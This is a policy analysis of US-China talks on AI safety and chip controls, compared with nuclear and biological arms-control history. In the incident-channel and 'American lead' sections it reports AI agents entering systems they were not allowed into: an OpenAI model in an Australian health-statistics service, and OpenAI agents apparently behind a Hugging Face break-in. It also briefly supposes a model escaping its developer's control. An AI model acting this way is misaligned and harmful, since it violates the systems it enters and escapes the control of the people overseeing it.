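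The Shenzhen talks produced much less in writing. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks includes Bessent's claim about military AI. Trump and Xi could have put it in writing, since they issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks with Vladimir Putin the same day.

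Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. In the strong version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that involve AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a weaker version, in which no "major military operation" starts without a human. Every army already meets the weak version, because generals plan and order major operations. The strong version would restrict drones that choose their own targets, yet American delegates in Geneva were reportedly opposing a binding agreement on such weapons that same week. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the administration has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

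On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so he may have changed his mind, though there is nothing in writing yet to confirm it.

### The November round and the incident channel

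It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. UDN reported in mid-November that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th and were preparing it through their trade talks. No other outlet seems to have given that date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month, which suggests that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen did not count as the round. By early December, no report of a meeting on the 27th had appeared. The delegations may have met quietly, or the meeting may have been postponed. UDN also reported that the two sides had agreed only to meet before the end of the year, but both governments specified November in their September statements.

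The incident channel does not appear to be working either. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries had agreed to set it up, but VOA noted that he did not say whether it was operational. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

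The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to report the incident under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

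A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo says both countries would need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. China is closer to this, having required network operators since November 2025 to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the United States has no general federal duty. Even under a strict duty, a company could not report its systems' role in an incident before discovering that role. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, the break-in took place on 11–13 July 2026, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the week between, the US government could not have told a Chinese victim of such an attack who was behind it, though that is when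 the victim would most want to know.

Chinese planners seem to want a stricter channel than the one Bessent described. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two countries agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also proposes a common scale for grading AI risks. Either government would find a reporting duty with consequences harder to accept than a telephone line, and it is not clear that Beijing would accept such a duty for its own companies.

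Military officials already hold similar talks. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another, on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The AI channel could be suspended in the same way. Beijing tends to treat such contacts as a favour it can withdraw when relations worsen, although both sides would need them in a crisis. A channel that technical staff use for routine incidents might be more likely to survive a dispute than one used only in emergencies.

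### What each side wants

Washington wants the AI talks to cover testing, human control and incident warnings, and to exclude chips. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's chip exports.

Beijing objects to that separation, but it has changed how it objects. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation raised the controls in the AI talks. Yuyuan Tantian's list for the November 2026 round does not include chips, and Beijing now protests mostly through its commerce and foreign ministries. Chinese commentators still present the controls as the main obstacle to better relations. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the "negative factors" it had introduced. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks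 the United States wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while Washington keeps its advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent describes American policy in similar terms.

### Rare earths as counter-pressure

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside motors, missiles and disk drives. It is also the main producer of gallium and germanium, which are used in some semiconductors. Beijing can withhold these materials to bargain for chips.

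China first used export controls on critical minerals against the United States on a large scale in December 2024. The day after the Biden administration extended its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences to export seven rare earths. Within weeks, Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant because it lacked magnets.

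The October 2025 controls would have gone further by requiring a Chinese licence for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which China condemns as long-arm jurisdiction.

Trump and Xi settled that dispute in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. So the two governments have already exchanged concessions on export controls, and they did so within three weeks.

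The suspensions now run for months at a time. On 24 November 2026, eight days after Washington released its rule on remote access to chips, China extended the pause on its gallium and germanium ban to 27 January 2027. The general licensing rules and the ban on sales to the American military remain in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A week earlier, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. By extending the pause only briefly, Beijing kept that threat available without ending the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

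Neither country can use this kind of pressure indefinitely. Each time China withholds minerals, other countries have more reason to pay for their own refineries, just as American chip controls have encouraged Chinese chipmakers. But building refineries and catching up with TSMC take years, so both threats are still strong.

### Chips in exchange for safety commitments

The United States could license a fixed number of advanced chips for China each year. In return, China could promise to test its strongest models before release, report serious incidents and let outsiders check that it did both. The nuclear powers once made a comparable offer, giving countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections.

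The main argument for such a trade is that safety talks currently offer Beijing little it wants, and chips would give it a reason to accept burdensome commitments. Washington could also deliver the chips in instalments and stop if China broke its promises, and the licensed chips would sit in data centres known to both governments. American leverage may also be shrinking. If Chinese companies will make comparable chips in five or ten years anyway, Washington can get more for access now than later.

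One objection to trading chips for safety promises is that Beijing could abandon its promise at any time, while the chips would keep working for years. The chips would also add to the computing power that the promise is meant to make safe. If Washington offered chips for safety promises, Beijing might hold back cooperation that it would otherwise give without a trade, such as warning of a model that had escaped its developer's control. And the Dutch and Japanese governments, which have restricted their own companies' sales on security grounds, would ask why the United States could sell what they could not.

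Beijing has its own reasons for not proposing the trade. Accepting chips on conditions would concede that Washington may set them. Access might also not last, since Washington has repeatedly rewritten its chip rules and has cut off foreign users of an American model at a few days' notice or less. Chinese buyers have taken few of the H200 chips already on offer. Beijing can also use minerals to bargain for relief from export controls, as it did in Busan, and it gives up less that way than by letting foreigners examine its AI companies.

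The United States and China could negotiate chips and AI rules together if they wanted to, because Bessent and He lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. States usually discuss the two subjects in separate places, with different ministries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Trump's cabinet is divided over selling chips to China. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured it, while Bessent is more hawkish, so an offer to Beijing would force the president to choose between the two men.

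### Relative gains

Suppose the trade would leave both countries better off than having no deal, the United States by 2 units and China by 4. If each government cared only about its own gain, both would accept. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states also care about the difference, because a partner that gains more today may use the advantage against them later. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

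**U = V − k(W − V)**

V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's. k measures how much the state cares about the gap between the two gains, so at k = 0 it considers only its own. The table applies the formula to three invented deals from the American point of view.

| Deal | US gain | Chinese gain | US satisfaction at k = 0.5 | US satisfaction at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
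| Chips for safety commitments | 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Chips for safety commitments, plus Chinese minerals worth 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At k = 1.5, the chip deal gives the United States 2 − 1.5 × (4 − 2) = −1, so Washington refuses it even though the deal would make the country better off. It accepts the incident channel however large k is, because neither side gains more than the other. This fits what the two governments have done so far, since a channel and a dialogue give neither an advantage.

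The third deal makes the trade acceptable to both sides by evening out the gains. Governments find that hard to do in practice, because nobody can say how many tonnes of gallium equal a promise to test models. The sides may even disagree about who gains more. Washington might think that China gains 4 from the chips and the United States gains 2 from the promises. Beijing might think that China gains 2 and the United States gains 4, because China would be opening its laboratories to its main rival in return for chips that Washington could stop supplying. With k at 1.5, both would refuse, because each would expect the other to gain twice as much.

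The size of k depends on whether a gain today can become power later. A state probably minds less if its rival learns to report accidents than if it gets faster chips. Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins" implies a very high k for anything that affects the race.

Relative gains can't explain everything here. If Beijing thought it was gaining more than Washington from the H200 sales, it would have let the chips in. It seems to care more about ending its dependence on American suppliers than about how much Washington gains.

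### Whether the American lead helps

Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him room to approve talks on AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A president who feared losing would probably see any contact as a risk. But the United States was ahead in 2024 too, and the talks lapsed after one meeting, so the lead alone cannot explain why the two governments agreed to resume them in May 2026. OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems in June and July, which may help explain why the governments added an incident channel in September.

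The American lead may also remove Washington's reason to concede anything. Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. By that reasoning, a limit that slowed American companies would make the country less safe, even if China observed it too. China has little reason to accept limits while it is behind, because they might keep it there. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on.

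The Cold War offers some support for this second view, since the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cap their long-range missiles in 1972, once the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up. Chan's point and McGuire's are compatible, because a country confident in its lead can safely talk without needing to give anything up, and Chan himself calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. If China caught up, Washington would have more reason to bargain and Beijing would have less to fear from a limit, though by then American chips might no longer be worth much to Beijing.

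## The comparison with nuclear export control

Nuclear technology is dual-use. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and a reactor that burns uranium also makes some plutonium. States have agreed on far more about nuclear technology than about chips, much of it while the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies. But their first attempt at an agreement failed in a dispute similar to those in AI negotiations today.

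### The Baruch Plan

The United Nations set up an atomic energy commission in January 1946. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American plan to it. His speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, own or manage every dangerous plant, and license and inspect the rest. This monopoly would make inspection easier, because if only the authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, inspectors who found someone else's would not need to work out what it was for.

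Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reported home in a secret cable that his draft convention would ban the use, production and possession of atomic weapons and require signatories to destroy their stocks within three months. A committee would meanwhile consider how to police the ban.

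Either order would have left one government exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one.

The two governments also disagreed about enforcement. In July Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October a scientific adviser to his delegation warned Moscow that the Soviet side seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but these would sit within the Security Council's system, where Moscow had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes these exchanges from Stalin's files.

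At the end of December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it despite the majority. According to a Department of Energy history, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

A better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A less cynical explanation is that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues argue this in one of the 43 works on nuclear lessons for AI reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025). Both explanations could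 be true, because a government that expects to be locked into second place has a strong reason to keep building.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the 1960s both superpowers had large arsenals, and neither wanted West Germany or anyone else to have nuclear weapons. They jointly drafted the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

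The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members agree to help one another obtain it. The five promise to pursue disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline.

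The treaty favoured the states that already had nuclear weapons by putting non-proliferation before disarmament, which settled an old dispute over which should come first. Most other governments accepted this because their neighbours gave up the option of building such weapons at the same time, and because many wanted reactors. They have complained ever since that the treaty set no deadline for disarmament.

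In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have the bomb, since Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American protection. But under the treaty, a member without nuclear weapons that decided to build one would be breaking international law, and inspectors might discover it.

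### What the inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, carries out inspections, which it calls safeguards. Its inspectors use a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded".

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
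| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment | 75 kg |

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that the IAEA's significant quantities are not the smallest amounts that make a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA's figures determine how often inspectors must visit, so adopting 4 kg would roughly double its plutonium inspections. Its members would have to pay for the extra visits, and Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded.

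Accounting is easiest where the material comes in separate pieces, such as the fuel assemblies of a reactor. Inspectors count them, check their identity and look for broken seals. It is harder in plants that handle powders, liquids or gases. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the operator divides such a plant into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically measures what is there. The difference between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for:

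**Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock**

Suppose an area begins with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and is found to hold 127 kg. It should hold 130 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. This does not prove theft, because every measurement has some error and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with its expected error, σ. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a false alarm rate of no more than 5 percent, they need σ to be at most 8 ÷ 3.3, or about 2.4 kg.

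Large plants cannot meet that standard with material accounting alone. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, would have a σ of 80 kg with a 1 percent measurement error. With one balance a year, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. The agency also uses cameras, seals, more frequent balances and resident inspectors at such plants. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, according to the IAEA. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency drew conclusions that year for 175 of the 190 states concerned.

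### Counting chips the same way

Nobody publishes a full count of AI chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company expected to ship 20 million Blackwell and Rubin processors over 2025 and 2026. He was counting the two dies in each package separately, so the total is about 10 million chips, or 5 million a year. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei add more.

There is no agreed significant quantity for chips. A rough substitute is the threshold in the American remote-access rule, which is 12 million TPP, or 334 of Nvidia's B200s. By that measure, 5 million chips as powerful as the B200 would amount to about 15,000 significant quantities. That number is less daunting than it looks, because the nuclear material under IAEA safeguards already amounts to more than 200,000.

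Chips even have an advantage over nuclear material, because they are always separate pieces and never a powder or a gas, but they are hard to track after they are sold. Most safeguarded plutonium is inside spent reactor fuel, in assemblies that weigh more than half a tonne and give off enough radiation to kill a thief. An H100 on a plug-in card weighs less than two kilograms and emits nothing a border detector could pick up. Hatz also notes that once a model has been trained, its weights can be copied and sent abroad without the chips, a risk that has no real nuclear equivalent.

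### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. Seven suppliers met in London the next year to prevent a repeat: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

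The group published its guidelines in 1978, along with a trigger list of reactors, fuel, heavy water and equipment designed specifically for enrichment or for extracting plutonium. To import anything on the list, a buyer must accept IAEA safeguards on the item and the material made with it, promise not to use it for explosives, protect it physically, and get consent before reselling it.

Commercial interests limited what the seven suppliers could agree on, much as they do with chips. West Germany had just sold Brazil a package that included enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. American and Canadian officials wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. France and West Germany refused, so the group did not adopt the condition. After 1978 the group did not hold another full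 meeting for 13 years.

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the declared material at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same site. It had bought much of the equipment from Western firms. The trigger list did not cover machine tools, special steels and vacuum pumps, which have many ordinary uses.

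The group met again that year, and in 1992 its members agreed for the first time to adopt a separate list of about 65 dual-use items and to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities before selling it anything on the trigger list. They also agreed to consult a member that had refused a dual-use sale before approving essentially the same one. Wassenaar members only have to report such a sale afterwards. In 1997 the IAEA wrote an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared work, and about 140 states have brought it into force.

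### Did the shocks produce the agreements?

The timing suggests that crises led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on export controls. Its first rules followed India's nuclear test. Its stronger rules followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program and were based on a proposal that France and West Germany had rejected in the 1970s. Between the two crises, the members let the group lapse.

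But the largest shock, the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, led only to the Baruch talks. The outcome seems to depend on who has to give something up. In 1975 and 1992, suppliers agreed to restrict other countries, at the cost of some sales. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union would have had to restrict themselves. A shock can get suppliers to stop competing for a contract, but it may do little to get rivals to accept limits on themselves.

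The effect also fades. India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, and ten years later the suppliers exempted it from their own rule.

The common hope that an AI disaster will bring governments together seems too simple. Several works in Hatz's review point out that governments have no shared view of AI's risks comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Even if an accident created one, Washington and Beijing would still have to limit their own companies.

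### The exception for India

The United States agreed in 2005 to open civilian nuclear trade with India, which it saw as a partner in Asia. The 1992 rule barred this trade because India kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors, so Washington needed the consent of all 45 countries then in the suppliers' group.

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand led the resistance. At the first meeting in August 2008, members proposed dozens of amendments, including an automatic end to trade if India tested again. The United States lobbied their capitals, India repeated its voluntary promise not to test, and on 6 September the group adopted the exemption without the automatic cut-off. Any of the three could have blocked it alone. In practice, a small state that uses its veto against the United States faces consequences in all its other dealings with Washington, and Russia does not face that pressure at Wassenaar.

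Supporters argued that the deal would put more Indian reactors under inspection, and it did, with India agreeing to place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards. Critics replied that India had received the civilian trade that other countries had gained by giving up weapons. Imported fuel also let India save its own uranium for bombs.

India applied to join the group in 2016 but has not been admitted. China has led the opposition, arguing that new members should belong to the NPT, as all 48 current members do. This is a principled objection, but China has weakened it by continuing to build reactors in Pakistan, which has no exemption from the group's rules. China says it agreed to those reactors before it joined the group in 2004. India joined the other three export control regimes, where China has no veto, between 2016 and 2018.

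The consensus rule has also slowed changes to the control lists. SIPRI reports that Russia has been vetoing new entries in this group as well as at Wassenaar, though the members still agreed on small updates in 2025.

### The review conference of 2026

The parties to the NPT meet every five years to review it and adopt their conclusions by consensus. The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without a final document, as had the previous two. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the last draft forward because he could see that it would fail.

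The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Single states had also blocked the earlier documents, the United States in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies.

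The document had already lost much of its content. The five nuclear powers publicly accused one another of arms build-ups but worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons was also removed, although Biden and Xi had affirmed that principle in Lima. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to reach consensus to the five powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament as well as the Iran war.

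These failures do less harm than a veto at Wassenaar, because the NPT's obligations stay in force even when its 191 parties can't agree on a document about them. The next conference is due in 2031.

Iran itself is a more serious problem for the treaty. Before the American strikes of June 2025, it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026). That contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Tehran that the agency aims to detect the loss of even one within a month. In June 2026, the agency could not say how large the stock was or where it was, according to the Daily Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*.

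The IAEA (2026) records that Iran told it the attacks had made normal inspection legally untenable. Washington answers that Iran was hiding things long before the attacks, and that uranium enriched to 60 percent has no civilian purpose. Whoever is right, the best-developed inspection system in the world depends on the inspected state letting inspectors in. A government asked to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres may also notice that Iran's inspected sites were bombed.

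### Which conditions chips share

| Condition | Nuclear material | Leading AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Seven at the group's founding, 48 now | Five places that nobody can quickly replace |
| Plants | Large, costly, hard to hide | A leading factory costs $20 billion or more |
| Dangerous amount | Set largely by physics | Changes as chips and software improve |
| Civilian and military versions | Power reactors mostly use uranium below 5 percent, weapons about 90 percent | The same chip |
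| Useful life | Plutonium lasts for thousands of years | A few years at the front rank |
| Who is to go without | States that have no bomb | Mainly China |

Chip control resembles nuclear export control, which is why so many proposals for AI, including those for a body like the IAEA, start from hardware. Advanced chips come from a few factories that satellites can see, so in this respect they are easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine.

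Chips become obsolete quickly, so regulators have to revise their thresholds every year or two, whereas a threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium does not go out of date. But a stolen chip soon loses much of its value, so a leak in the controls does less lasting damage.

The main difference is that chip controls offer no bargain like the NPT's. China gets nothing in return for going without the chips, and Washington cannot easily offer it a civilian version because the same chips have both civilian and military uses.

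The United States and China are also on opposite sides of the chip controls, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were on the same side in the suppliers' group. In 1975 American officials were denying computers to the Soviet Union through CoCom while negotiating with Soviet officials in London to keep bomb-making equipment from other countries. Today's chip controls resemble CoCom, but there is no counterpart to the London talks. Similar talks could cover something that neither Washington nor Beijing wants third parties to have, such as AI models that help a terrorist group make a pathogen. An agreement would be harder to run than the suppliers' group because Chinese companies already give away many of their models, but it would not require either government to fall behind the other.

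## The comparison with biological and chemical weapons control

States have banned both biological and chemical weapons, but only the chemical ban provides for inspections. Governments spent six years trying to add inspections to the biological ban before the United States ended the attempt in 2001. Both fields are dual-use throughout. Equipment used to make vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a chemical used to make mustard gas is also used in ink. Supplier countries coordinate their export controls in both fields through the Australia Group, the only export control regime that does not include Russia.

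### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties promise never to make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The drafters didn't need a list of forbidden organisms, so the ban also covers viruses unknown in 1972.

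The Biological Weapons Convention gives its parties no formal way to check on one another. A government with suspicions can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an inquiry. Russia made the only such complaint, in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

The superpowers accepted the ban on biological weapons in 1972 because it required little of them. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, seeing little military use for them, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. Moscow then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

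Even so, few states have built biological weapons, and the convention now has 190 parties by the count of SIPRI (2026).

### The draft protocol

In 1994 the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to draft a legally binding protocol that would strengthen the convention. It met from 1995 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth and worked by consensus. Delegations put brackets around any wording they disputed. In the March 1997 draft, printed by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), a single sentence on initial declarations has brackets around the 60-day deadline, the organisation that would receive them and the word "verification". Four years later, so many brackets remained that Tóth wrote a complete text himself, guessing at compromises. It would have worked in three stages:

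- **Declarations.** Each state would report its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, certain vaccine plants and some work with dangerous organisms.
- **Visits.** A new organisation would choose declared sites at random and send a small team for about two days, with two weeks' notice. The host would decide how much the team saw. Other visits could clear up doubts about a declaration.
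- **Investigations.** A state that suspected a violation could ask for an inquiry into a particular site or an unusual outbreak of disease.

Several delegations endorsed Tóth's text when the group met in July 2001. According to the Acronym Institute, some of their colleagues suspected them of trying to "score cheap points" before an expected American rejection. A government that disliked the text could safely praise it if it expected Washington to block it.

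### The American rejection and the replies

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the protocol. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reported the same day that the United States had also rejected further efforts to negotiate an agreement of this kind. India's ambassador was still telling the group that he expected to conclude a protocol (Sood, 2001, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*).

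Mahley's main objection, in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance". A fermenter, the tank in which microbes multiply, can make vaccine one week and anthrax the next. Visitors who arrive after two weeks' notice would find a clean vaccine plant whether or not it had made anthrax, and a government with a secret weapons laboratory would not declare it. A reassuring visit might even do harm if it led others to relax.

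He also warned that visits would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry's association, PhRMA, had argued for years against random visits, though it could accept investigations of suspected violations. Its members' most valuable secrets are often microbes that a company may spend years breeding to produce more of a drug. A competitor with a sample could grow its own supply.

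Washington's third concern was that the protocol would weaken export control regimes (Kellerhals 2001, *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*). Iran, China, Pakistan and others wanted a protocol that limited the Australia Group's controls. Those demands might have caused the talks to fail even if Washington had stayed.

*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision to reject the protocol "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Pearson had run Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, which would have had to admit visitors under the protocol. Two weeks before the decision, James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told Congress that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that completing it would still make the United States safer (Mahley, 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

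The critics were probably right about trade secrets, since the host would have controlled access and drug companies already admit government inspectors who check product quality. The point about violators is harder to answer, but supporters could cite Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, used to feed microbes, in a single year, when its hospitals needed perhaps 200 kg. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes, and in 1995 it admitted having made biological weapons. Records can therefore expose a programme even when the fermenters are clean. But those inspectors had far greater powers than Tóth's visitors would have had, which somewhat supports Mahley's view that the protocol was too weak.

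Washington may also have had an unstated reason to dislike the declarations. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The factory made only harmless microbes, but a rival government could have used it as evidence against the United States.

Mahley told reporters that the biological weapons ban still bound all 143 parties without a protocol, according to Washington File (2001). That was true, which made the protocol easy to abandon. The parties had agreed to the ban in 1972 without asking for anything in return, so the protocol's supporters had no concession left to withhold. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and that year's review conference broke up without agreement. The group has not met since, though its mandate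 formally survives.

### The working group of 2022

The parties returned to verification at their December 2022 review conference, where they set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and allowed it to consider legally binding measures. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the mandate, which required the group to work by consensus and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said it had broken a "21-year-old deadlock".

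The group missed its target, held an extra session in February 2026 and met again in August. By then the delegations had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But each agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails.

The most developed parts of the draft would create one body to review advances in science and another to help countries with peaceful biology. The chair's version of October 2025 would also have increased the convention's staff from four to seven. For verification, it recommended only another working group, which would discuss declarations, on-site checks and perhaps a permanent organisation. That group would also decide by consensus and would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. In August, delegations were still disputing whether the group could consider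 legally binding measures, a point on which the United States had raised questions.

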